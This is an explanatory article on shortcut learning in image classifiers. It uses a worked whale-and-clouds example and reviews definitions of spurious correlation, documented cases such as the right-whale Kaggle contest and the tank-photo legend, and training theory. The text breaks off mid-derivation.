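# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: the whale photographs and the clouds

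## What a shortcut is, explained with whales and clouds

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "whale" or "no whale". Engineers collect photographs, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers do not write the rule that connects photographs to labels themselves. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of these numbers or more, so the rule is hard to read from them directly.

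The labels give the correct answers for the training photographs but don't determine how a classifier reaches them. If most photographs of whales also show a cloudy sky, a rule that detects clouds will sort the collection almost as well as a rule that detects whales. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on the training photographs and on test photographs like them but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped several older research topics under that name, including dataset bias and the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

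The whales and clouds are a convenient example because the arithmetic is short. The example and its numbers are made up, and whether a real classifier ever made this particular mistake is a separate historical question.

### A thousand photographs of the sea

Suppose a team has 1,000 correctly labeled photographs taken from boats, 500 showing a whale and 500 showing only water. The sky is cloudy in 475 of the whale photographs and in 25 of the others.

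A feature is any property of a photograph that a rule could use. The whale is the core feature, because the label describes whether one is present, and the clouds are the shortcut feature, which a rule could use instead. Photographs with the same label and the same shortcut feature form a group, so the collection has four groups, whale or no whale, each with or without clouds. The simplest shortcut is to answer "whale" whenever the sky is cloudy and "no whale" otherwise.

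| Group | Photographs | Answer of the cloud rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale, cloudy sky | 475 | whale | 100% |
| Whale, clear sky | 25 | no whale | 0% |
| No whale, cloudy sky | 25 | whale | 0% |
| No whale, clear sky | 475 | no whale | 100% |

The cloud rule is right on 950 of 1,000 photographs, or 95%. Standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, tries to minimise the average error over the training set, and the cloud rule does well by that measure. All its errors are in two groups, each with 2.5% of the photographs, where it is wrong every time. The average weights each group's error rate by its share of the photographs, so these two groups produce an average error of 5%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, is 0%.

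The usual test of a classifier does not reveal this problem. Before training, engineers set aside part of the collection as a held-out test set, then measure accuracy on those photographs because they were not used in training. A random split gives the held-out photographs the same mixture of whales and clouds as the rest, so the cloud rule scores about 95% on them too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of testing, because test photographs often contain the same misleading associations as the training photographs, and average accuracy therefore overstates how well a classifier will do elsewhere.

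Now the team takes the classifier to a coast where whales turn up in all kinds of weather. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the photographs a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. If half the new photographs contain a whale, and whales are equally likely under cloudy and clear skies, the cloud rule is right 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss. This is true however cloudy the coast is, because more cloud makes the rule right about more photographs of whales but wrong about equally many more photographs of empty water. The rule is always wrong about whales under a clear sky.

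### How clouds and whales come to go together

Whales don't require clouds, but the two could appear together in the photographs because of when, where or how the team took them. Perhaps the team photographed whales on a few overcast days when a pod was near, and filled the other half of the collection during a sunny week. Perhaps one boat worked a foggy feeding ground and another a sheltered coast. The whales may arrive in a season that is mostly grey. Or the whale-watching boat may have carried a camera that made every sky look pale and flat, in which case "cloudy" would be a mark of the camera. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* gives a similar example from medicine. Each hospital puts its own watermark on its electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and a model that predicts heart disease can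 use the watermark instead of anything in the tracing.

A causal diagram shows this structure as variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. *Causality matters in medical imaging* defines A as a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values changes how likely B is, with everything else held constant. In the version with seasons, one arrow runs from the season to the sky, because some months are cloudier than others. Another runs from the season to the presence of whales, because whales migrate. A third runs from the presence of whales to the label. No arrow joins the sky and the presence of whales, since painting a blue sky into one of the photographs would not remove the whale or make the label wrong.

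The season in this diagram is a confounder, something about how the photographs were taken that affects both the label and another feature, and so links the two. Some machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, which here would be the clouds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, advises against that usage and keeps the word for the common cause.

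The same survey distinguishes associations that exist in the world from those created only by sampling. If whales visit the area in the cloudy season, even a perfectly representative collection of photographs from that area would show the association. If the team happened to sail on cloudy days, a better sailing schedule would remove it. A classifier trained on the 1,000 photographs cannot distinguish the two cases, because the photographs would look the same in both.

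### Adding a cue from the whale itself

The cloud rule ignores the whale, but a real classifier would probably combine everything in the picture that helps. Suppose it also has a whale cue, a detector of dark backs and tail flukes. The cue responds to 90% of the photographs with a whale and to 10% of those without, because it sometimes mistakes waves or driftwood for a whale. Suppose too that the cue is independent of the clouds within each class, so it responds to whale photographs equally often under grey and blue skies, and the same is true for photographs of empty water.

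The best way to combine two such cues is to add their log-odds, which is valid because the cues are independent within each class. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Half the photographs are of whales, so the odds start at 1 to 1 and the log-odds at zero. A cloudy sky appears in 95% of whale photographs and 5% of the rest, so it multiplies the odds of a whale by 95/5 = 19 and adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the log-odds. A clear sky subtracts 2.94. The whale cue multiplies the odds by 90/10 = 9 when it responds, which adds ln 9 = 2.20, and it subtracts 2.20 when it does not.

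A clearly seen whale under a clear sky therefore gets a score of 2.20 − 2.94, or −0.75 when calculated from the unrounded values. This converts to a 32% probability of "whale", so the classifier labels the photograph "no whale".

Counting gives the same result. A collection ten times as large would have 250 photographs of a whale under a clear sky, and the cue would respond to 225 of them. It would also have 4,750 photographs of empty water under a clear sky, and the cue would respond, wrongly, to 475 of them. Of the 700 clear-sky photographs in which the cue responds, only 225 (32%) would contain a whale, so "probably no whale" is the correct inference from the training data.

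The outcome depends on which cue is more reliable. Suppose clouds had matched the label only 80% of the time, with 400 cloudy photographs among the 500 whales and 100 among the rest. The cloud cue's weight would then be ln 4 = 1.39, less than the whale cue's 2.20, so the whale cue would determine the prediction in every case.

| What the photograph shows | Probability of "whale" if clouds match the label 95% of the time | The same if they match 80% of the time |
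|---|---|---|
| Cloudy sky, whale cue responds | 99% | 97% |
| Cloudy sky, no response | 68% | 31% |
| Clear sky, whale cue responds | 32% | 69% |
| Clear sky, no response | 1% | 3% |

In the 95% column, the sky determines the answer in every row. The combined classifier therefore makes the same decisions as the cloud rule alone, with 95% accuracy in training, 50% on the new coast and 0% on whales under a clear sky. The whale cue changes only how confident the classifier is, so a classifier can contain a serviceable whale detector and still make the same mistakes as one without it. Training would still lead the classifier to use the cue, because the usual measure of error, the log-loss, is lower when the classifier is more confident in correct answers. The log-loss for each photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Its average is 0.33 with the whale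 cue alone, 0.20 with clouds alone and 0.12 with both.

When the clouds are 80% reliable, the classifier gets 90% of clear-sky whales right. It still uses the clouds, however, so a clear sky lowers its confidence in such a whale from 90% to 69%. The tipping point is 90%, where the two cues are equally reliable.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that standard training is meant to find the best possible predictor for the training distribution, and in cases like this one that predictor itself depends on the shortcut. This can happen without any bug in the training procedure, and a better optimiser would only reach the same classifier sooner.

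The two-valued whale cue is a simplification. A real network could give more weight to a whale that fills the frame than to one that is a speck. A cue that was right 99% of the time would have a weight of ln 99 = 4.60 and easily outweigh the clouds. If the cue were never wrong, the clouds would add no information, and the best predictor would ignore them. Puli and colleagues stress that many picture-labelling tasks are like this, because the object fully determines the label, and that trained networks still depend on shortcuts in them. The log-odds argument cannot explain those cases, so the explanation has to come from how training proceeds and which features it picks up most easily.

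### Passing the test and failing elsewhere

Most later work starts from the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder tests, including real-world use. A benchmark is a public collection of test items on which researchers compare their systems. Geirhos and colleagues sort all the rules a classifier could follow by which tests they pass. Most possible rules, such as "answer whale if the picture contains a blue pixel", do not fit even the training photographs. Overfitted rules fit the training photographs but fail on held-out ones. Shortcuts fit both but fail on photographs that differ in some systematic way. Geirhos and colleagues call the rule that passes all of these tests the intended solution.

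Their own demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy dropped to random guessing, because it had learned location. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing the network on pictures with the old layout could not show which rule it had learned. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper, three of the same researchers conclude that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People have a strong habit of classifying by shape,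 but nothing in the training set conveyed that habit to the network.

The whale collection contains 50 exceptions to the cloud rule, so a faultless whale detector would score 100%, against 95% for the cloud rule. Training can therefore improve the score by finding such a detector. In the stars and moons, location and shape were perfectly aligned, so neither rule could outscore the other.

The gap between a good score and the ability it was supposed to measure is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues tell of laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which was odd, given how poor a rat's colour vision is. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the skill disappeared. (The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so the story has the standing of a good anecdote.)

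### Overfitting, wrong labels and adversarial examples

Three other faults can produce similar errors, and each calls for a different remedy.

An overfitted whale classifier has memorised accidental details of individual photographs, such as a gull in the corner of one or an odd wave in another. Those details do not recur in the held-out photographs, so the classifier scores high in training and low on the test, and this gap is how the overfitting can be detected. The cloud rule produces no such gap. The two faults can also occur together and mask each other. A large network might use clouds to classify the 950 photographs that fit the pattern and memorise the 50 that do not. It would then score 100% in training and about 95% on the held-out set, which looks like slight, harmless overfitting. Puli and colleagues observed this combination in a simple linear classifier trained on artificial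 data, which used the shortcut for the examples that fitted it and classified the exceptions by fitting random noise.

Wrong labels are errors in the answers the classifier is trained to reproduce. If the team had labelled 50 photographs of empty sea as whales, someone could find the mistakes by checking the photographs again. In the example every label is right, so rechecking all 1,000 photographs would find no errors. Shortcuts and wrong labels overlap only if the labellers use the shortcut themselves, for instance by marking a distant shape as a whale because they expect whales on grey days.

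Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change a classifier's answer. The whale under a blue sky is an unaltered photograph, and any viewer can see what is different about it. But Geirhos and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the invisible changes act on patterns that really do predict the label in the training data. A backdoor attack resembles shortcut learning more closely. The attacker adds photographs with a small visual mark to the training set, all under one label, and the trained classifier then gives that label to anything bearing the mark. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats this as a shortcut planted on purpose.

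### Why more photographs from the same boats do not help

More data is the standard remedy for overfitting because accidents of single photographs average out, but it does much less for a shortcut. If the team goes on sailing as before until it has a million photographs, it will have about 475,000 cloudy whales and 25,000 clear-sky ones. The proportions are the same, so clouds still multiply the odds by 19 and still have a weight of 2.94. The larger collection only makes the estimate of this misleading association more precise. With 500 whale photographs, the 95% share of cloudy ones is uncertain by about one percentage point; with 500,000, by about three hundredths of a point. Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts also remain in real collections when the number of images grows by orders of magnitude.

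More photographs can help indirectly. With 25,000 clear-sky whales, a network may learn a better whale detector. If the detector's reliability rose from 90% to 97%, the core cue would weigh 3.48 and outweigh the clouds. This depends on the network having the capacity to improve, and it would strengthen the core cue without reducing the weight of the clouds.

Adding photographs from a different source directly weakens the link between clouds and the label. If the team adds 1,000 pictures from the coast where clouds and whales are unrelated, with half of each class cloudy, clouds match the label in 72.5% of the combined 2,000 pictures and have a weight of 0.97. The whale cue now outweighs the clouds, and the classifier gives a clearly seen whale under a clear sky a 77% probability of being a whale. The team could also give extra weight to the 50 exceptions already in the collection. Choosing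 a new source takes judgement, though, because the team has to suspect the clouds before it can look for photographs that break the link.

### What makes a correlation "spurious"

The association between clouds and whales is a spurious correlation, meaning a correlation between a feature and a label that holds in the data collected but not in general. Researchers who study the problem do not agree on what that term means. The correlation exists in the data whether or not a classifier uses it, and a classifier that does use it has learned a shortcut.

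Statisticians were the first to use the term "spurious correlation". The entry *Spurious Correlation* in the International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science traces it back to at least 1897, to Pearson, and defines it, in common use, as an association that arises because two variables both depend on a third that the analyst left out. The stock example, from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is an imaginary friend who tests the theory that storks bring babies. On this view, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, so the correlation between the clouds and the whales is spurious because both depend on the season.

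A correlation can be reliable without being causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither affects the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but moonlight still predicts the tide quite well. The same could be true of clouds and whales. If the whales visit a certain bay every year in the cloudy season, and the classifier is used only on photographs taken there, it will continue to be right 95% of the time by relying on the clouds.

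Other definitions leave out causation and rely only on statistical association. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if its presence changes the probability of that label in the training data. Read literally, this definition covers the whale as well as the clouds, because a visible whale changes the probability of the label "whale" more than anything else could. Since the definition only identifies candidates, *UNMASK* adds a second step that checks which of them the classifier relies on.

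Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used restaurant reviews to compare the numerical and the causal meaning. If the reviewers in a collection like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, although replacing it with "sushi" in a given sentence would not change the verdict. So a feature can be informative without being a cause. The reverse happens in a collection where negated and plain sentences are equally common among good and bad reviews. Neither "delicious" nor "isn't" then predicts anything by itself, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concluded that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject matter. The counts in the whale photographs, for example, are compatible with clouds causing whales, and we need to know something about the sea to rule that out.

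Surveys of the field have run into the same difficulty. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rightly objects that this leaves out the worst case. If all 500 whale photographs had been cloudy and all the others clear, the clouds would have predicted the label perfectly in the data but would still have been spurious. That survey proposes calling a correlation spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task as intended, and accepts that relevance then changes with the task. If the task were to sort the photographs by weather, the clouds would be the core feature and the whale would be the spurious one.

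Two formal definitions take into account the conditions in which a classifier is used. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define shortcut features as those whose relationship with the target does not hold across settings. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) more exactly defines a feature as spurious if in training it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in use it carries none. The clouds fit this definition because the whale cue is imperfect. If the cue were perfect, the core feature would lack no information about the label, and the clouds would not count as spurious. The definition therefore excludes the cases that Puli and colleagues found most puzzling.

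In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and list three candidates: features that fail under distribution shift, features whose link to the label is not causal, and features that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt. Their definition compares two features by how a given classifier treats pairs of photographs. The cloud rule always gives different answers for pairs that differ in the sky but agree on the whale, even though their labels match. It always gives the same answer for pairs that agree on the sky but differ in the whale, even though their labels differ. This is the greatest possible dependence on the wrong feature, so the cloud rule scores 1 on their scale of shortcut bias, while a faultless whale detector scores 0. The measure is useful because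 it needs no theory of where the clouds came from. But Li and colleagues also prove that, whenever a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature in this sense, which makes the term broad enough to cover nearly every error a classifier makes.

Bell and Wang instead looked at how researchers use the term in practice. They drew 200 papers at random from the 713 that matched their search, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 that others cite often. In these 65 papers, they found four reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. A correlation with clouds can be spurious for all four reasons, including harm if a ship relies on the classifier to avoid hitting whales.

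The four reasons sometimes conflict. Bell and Wang's clearest example is a filter for abusive comments. Online, mentions of some minority groups correlate with abuse because those groups attract so much of it. The correlation is stable and generalises, but a filter that uses it will still delete harmless comments by and about the people it was meant to protect. Bell and Wang add that papers which appeal to generalisation rarely specify the new conditions. No rule works under all conceivable conditions, so any correlation could count as spurious unless the relevant ones are specified. For the whale classifier, we would need to know where the boats will go next.

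## Reported cases, from whale photographs to the tank story

The whale and cloud example is known only as an illustration. Nobody seems to have published a first-hand report of a classifier that made this mistake. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a long essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists real failures involving insects, fish and X-rays, but none with whales and clouds.

Both parts of the example resemble reported cases. A contestant in a whale-recognition competition found that his network's answers seemed to depend on the waves. That network is well documented, but the waves did not help it. In an old story, an army network learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks. This would be a textbook shortcut, but the network probably never existed.

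### A network that could not tell the whales apart

The competition took place on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration wanted to speed up its monitoring of North Atlantic right whales, of which fewer than 500 remain. Researchers photograph the whales from the air and identify them by their callosities, patches of rough skin on the head that form a different white pattern on each animal. Matching the photographs by hand is slow, so contestants had to write a program that identified the individual whale in each photograph. Every photograph showed a right whale, so the water could help a program tell the whales apart only if it differed from one whale to the next.

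Felix Lau's *Recognizing and Localizing Endangered Right Whales with Extremely Deep Neural Networks* describes the entry that finished second. Lau had 4,237 photographs of 427 whales, an average of about ten each, although 24 appeared only once. His first network took each whole photograph, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and returned a probability for every whale. Its log loss was about 5.8 on photographs held out from training.

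A program that gives each of the 427 whales an equal chance assigns 1/427 to the right one, so its log loss is ln 427, or about 6.06. Lau's network had a log loss of 5.8, which is roughly equivalent to guessing at random among 330 whales, since e to the power 5.8 is about 330. This small gain may not have come from the pictures. Some whales had many more photographs than others, so a program that ignored the pictures and favoured the often-photographed whales would also beat 6.06. For example, if half the whales had three times as many photographs as the other half, such a program would score 5.93.

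Lau had expected better, because the pictures contain little besides a whale and water. To find out what the network was using, he slid a black box across a photograph and recorded how the probabilities changed. The heatmap suggested that the network depended on the waves rather than the whale's head.

This looks like the cloud rule, but training favours a shortcut because it works on photographs like the training ones, and this one barely worked. Recognising waves could have worked if several photographs of one whale came from the same flight and so shared the same sea and light. Lau split his photographs at random, so some from that flight would probably have landed on each side of the split, and a network that recognised the water would have scored well. His scored barely better than chance. Lau's explanation was that the whales' names gave too weak a training signal for the network to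 find the head in such a small collection. The heatmap should also be read with some caution, because it records very small changes. The network typically gave the correct whale a probability of 0.3%, so covering part of the picture could not lower it by much.

### Cropping and turning the heads

Lau next trained a separate network to draw a box around the whale's head, using boxes that another contestant had shared, and gave the classifier only the contents of the box. The log loss fell to about 5, equivalent to guessing at random among about 150 whales. If the waves had been the main obstacle, removing most of them should have helped far more. Lau concluded that the classifier still could not focus on the callosities, so his next version also rotated each crop so that the heads all pointed the same way. He also briefly tried a network with a built-in zooming step, trained only on the whales'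 names. It zoomed in on waves instead of heads, though he could not rule out a bug.

Bogucki, Cygan and colleagues (2018), in *Applying deep learning to right whale photo identification*, describe the competition entry that beat 363 other teams. Their system found the whale's head and located two points on it, one at the tip and one just below the blowholes. It then scaled and rotated the picture so that both points were always in the same place. They called the results passport photos. The final network identified the whale correctly in 87.44% of 2,493 test photographs.

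The team also gave its networks extra tasks, such as judging whether a whale's callosity pattern was continuous or broken. The winners' earlier blog post, *Which whale is it, anyway?* (Bogucki, Cygan and colleagues, 2016), explains that such a task can only be solved by using the whale's head, so it should discourage a network from fitting "random patterns on the water".

| System | Log loss | Like choosing at random among |
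|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each whale | 6.06 | 427 whales |
| Lau, whole photograph | about 5.8 | 330 whales |
| Lau, cropped head | about 5 | 150 whales |
| Winning team, network that located the two points | about 2.2 | 9 whales |
| Winning team, final entry | 0.596 | 1.8 whales |

The scores come from different sets of held-out photographs, and the two teams counted different numbers of whales (the winners give 447), so only large differences, such as the drop from 5 to 2.2, mean much. The network that scored 2.2 worked on cropped but unaligned heads, much as Lau's second classifier did, but it had to locate the two points and classify the callosities as well as name the whale. Many other details differed, but the result fits Lau's idea that the names alone were too weak a signal. It also suggests that training a network to locate the useful detail can matter more than removing the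 background.

The winning network's 87% accuracy does not prove that it used only callosities, because the test photographs came from the same surveys as the training photographs. The team took a precaution relevant to clouds by randomly varying the colours of the training pictures to compensate for differences in weather, cameras and the angle of the sun. Bogucki and colleagues looked through the 313 photographs that the system got wrong and found nothing special about them.

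### What a network uses in a humpback's tail

In *What Identifies a Whale by Its Fluke?* (2020), Kierdorf, Garcke and colleagues checked more directly which cues a network uses for humpback whales, which experts recognise by the flukes, or tail. They took photographs from another Kaggle contest, covered one part of a picture at a time, as Lau had done, and grouped the resulting heatmaps. They concluded that the network had picked up characteristics that a whale expert considers important. The pictures were cropped to the fluke, which left little background for the network to exploit.

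*A Whale's Tail* (Marcos, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the earlier network used the shape of the entire fluke and not particular marks on it. The study's expert, by contrast, tended to pick out a few small areas when comparing two photographs. This finding and the earlier account can both be right, since experts use fluke shape too. But some regions outside the fluke also counted against the correct whale, and Marcos and colleagues suspected that the network was using an artefact of the photo collection.

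They then built a network that could use only ten small spots as evidence. It identified the whale correctly in 86% of the held-out photographs, against 82% for the same network without that restriction. The most influential spots lay along the rear edge of the fluke, near the notch in the middle. This part is sensible to use because scars and wear change it less than the tips, but Marcos and colleagues also point out that the front edge is under water in many of the photographs. The network largely ignored the front edge and the tips even where the expert found them informative. How people photograph whales can therefore affect which parts of the whale a network uses, even when the background plays no role.

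### The tank story and its many versions

The tank story has circulated for decades as a warning about neural networks. One well-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has used it in arguments about the goals of AI systems. In this version, the US Army wants to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train a network on half of them, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network does no better than chance, because the researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. The problem is the same as in the whale example, except that the correlation is perfect rather than 95%.

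Yudkowsky himself wrote that the story might or might not be true. Gwern collected dozens of tellings and found that almost every detail varies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, whose 1992 article is the earliest printed version in the collection, reverse the weather, putting the tanks in sunshine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that someone had developed two rolls of film differently. In Blay Whitby's introduction to AI, the army used the range in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch, so the angle of the shadows showed which photographs had tanks. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moved the events to the Gulf War and ended with robot tanks that fired wildly on hazy days. One man remembered that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons.

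The versions also differ on what went wrong. In some, the network fails on new photographs of the same kind, which would be overfitting rather than a shortcut.

Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, looked for the original source of the tank story. He noticed that the Dreyfus brothers' article introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks), while Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats the passage almost word for word but leaves out "the legend of". Neither text gives a source. Kaufman thought that someone had probably made the story up. He argued that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none of them had come forward to correct the story. He had also assumed that the research could only date from the 1980s, but he corrected this in 2017 after a reader pointed him to a paper from 1964.

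Teachers still use the tank story. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, calls it a classic example and says the network was counting blue pixels in the sky, though its account begins with "Legend has it".

### Fredkin's remark and the research of the 1960s

The best candidate for the story's origin is a question from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, which Gwern reproduces, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. A speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin remarked that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin does not mention anyone testing this idea, and his memory of the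 meeting may be unreliable after fifty years.

Laveen Kanal, an engineer at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, later described a real project there to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. The system had several layers of simple units, like a neural network, but Kanal's team calculated the connection strengths with statistical methods instead of adjusting them step by step. By his account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The funding promised for the next stage then went to a rival approach based on optics. Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall published a paper on the method in 1964, and neither that paper nor Kanal's recollections mention a failure.

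Gwern also doubts that this system could have made the mistake. Before reducing its photographs to black and white, the team applied an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form, it multiplies a pixel's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the four pixels around it. If every pixel becomes brighter by b, the result changes by 4b − 4b = 0, so the overall brightness of a photograph does not affect the result. In a 1962 report, the group gave this as a reason for using the operation. This is a good answer to Fredkin's suggestion about brightness, but the operation would not remove shadows, which have edges and feature in the Dreyfus version. Gwern adds, however, that the photographs appear to have been taken in similar light and from too low an altitude to show clouds.

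In Gwern's reconstruction, Fredkin heard a talk about the Philco-Ford work and asked about a possible flaw, and people who repeated his question came to describe the flaw as real. The researchers could not reply with their later results because the Army had classified them. As the story spread, people filled in the missing details, until the Dreyfus brothers put a version into print.

The case against the story as usually told is strong. No version names the researchers or a report, the details contradict each other, and the one known project that resembles it seems to have succeeded. The account of how the story began is more speculative. Fredkin's email doesn't identify the speaker or the project, and the silence of people who worked on secret military research is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A similar legend may be forming around a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies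 by the snow in the photographs. Its makers trained it badly on purpose, but at least one later writer describes the flaw as an accident.

### Fingers, bubbles and fishing boats

A better-documented example of the same problem as in the tank story involves the tench, a freshwater fish. It is one of 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Anglers like to pose with their catch, so many of the training photographs show a person holding the fish. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) altered pictures to make a classifier more confident that they showed a tench, and human fingers and even faces appeared in them. AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) describes similar tench images generated by a neural network, in which the fish has no clear head or tail but there are many exaggerated fingers.

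The same method produced the bars of diving cages for "white shark", because photographers who get close to these sharks need protection. For "granny smith", an apple variety, it produced the watermarks of photo agencies. Only 90 of the 1,300 training photographs of these apples (about 7%) have a watermark, but a rare mark can still be strong evidence for a label if it is much rarer under other labels. These altered pictures show that fingers, cages and watermarks raise the classifier's score, but not how often it would miss a tench lying on a riverbank.

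Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described making a mistake similar to the one in the tank story. His team kept 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so each class had its own pattern of bubbles. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In the statement, which Gwern quotes, Dietterich called this "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He advised randomising the order of the photographs even without knowing what might go wrong. Dietterich gives no accuracy figures, but he was in charge of the project and describes both the cause of the mistake and how it was discovered.

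In a Kaggle contest on identifying fish caught on commercial boats, the problem showed up in the classifier's score on new photographs, rather than through inspection of the classifier as in the insect case. Gidi Shperber, a contestant, wrote in 2017 that a standard network solved the task almost immediately on the photographs he had, then failed on the contest's validation set. The boat in the picture had been enough to predict the kind of fish. This case fits the definition of a shortcut better than Lau's whales do.

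AI Weirdness (2018) reported that Microsoft's image-labelling service had tagged sheep in a landscape that contained none. If sheep often appeared on green hills in the training photographs, that would explain the error, but outsiders cannot check this without access to those photographs or to the network.

### From single cases to how often it happens

Cases like the insects and the fish show that shortcuts arise in ordinary projects without anyone planting them, even when the people involved know the danger. These cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many classifiers people have trained and checked without finding a problem. Reporting is also uneven. Some shortcuts go unreported because nobody notices them, or because researchers would rather not publish an embarrassing mistake. However, people are more likely to write about a network that confuses fish with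 fingers than about one that correctly recognises fish by their fins.

Gwern takes the shortage of good examples as a sign that the problem is seldom serious. If biased photo collections often made working systems useless, people should be able to name many such systems and would not need a fifty-year-old fiction. The argument has some force, especially since several of the known cases came to light before anyone relied on the classifier. But it depends on failures being noticed and published, and it counts only those that make a system useless, which excludes a classifier that works well in most conditions but fails on whales under a clear sky. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers have to choose photo collections or classifiers without knowing which ones are faulty, and examine them all in the same way.

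## Theory of why training favours the shortcut

The log-odds calculation explains why training uses good predictors such as the bubbles in the insect photographs, but not why networks also depend on features that predict the label less well than the core feature does. To explain this dependence, theorists track how training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights.

### Predictivity and availability

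*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Clouds can fill half the frame and change its overall brightness, while a whale may be a small dark shape among waves, so the clouds could be more available even if the whale is more predictive.

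Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two features, each spread over the same 100 input numbers. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. They made the other feature more available by multiplying its signal, then compared the trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias. On pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, ResNet-18, a widely used image network, also relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller shape's.

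### Two features trained from zero

A very small model shows how availability can override predictivity. The label y is +1 for a whale and −1 for no whale. The cloud feature is +a under a cloudy sky and −a under a clear one, where a is the feature's size, and its sign matches the label with probability p. The whale cue has the same form, with its own a and p. The model computes f, a weighted sum of the two features, and predicts a whale if f is positive.

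Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average log-loss. The log-loss for one photograph is ln(1 + e^(−yf)). Each photograph pushes the weight of a feature x by yx, multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At the start that probability is ½ for every photograph, so the average push is half the average of yx. Since yx is +a with probability p and −a with probability 1 − p, its average is a(2p − 1).

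The contribution to the output is the weight times the feature, which brings in a second factor of a. It therefore grows at an initial rate proportional to

a²(2p − 1).

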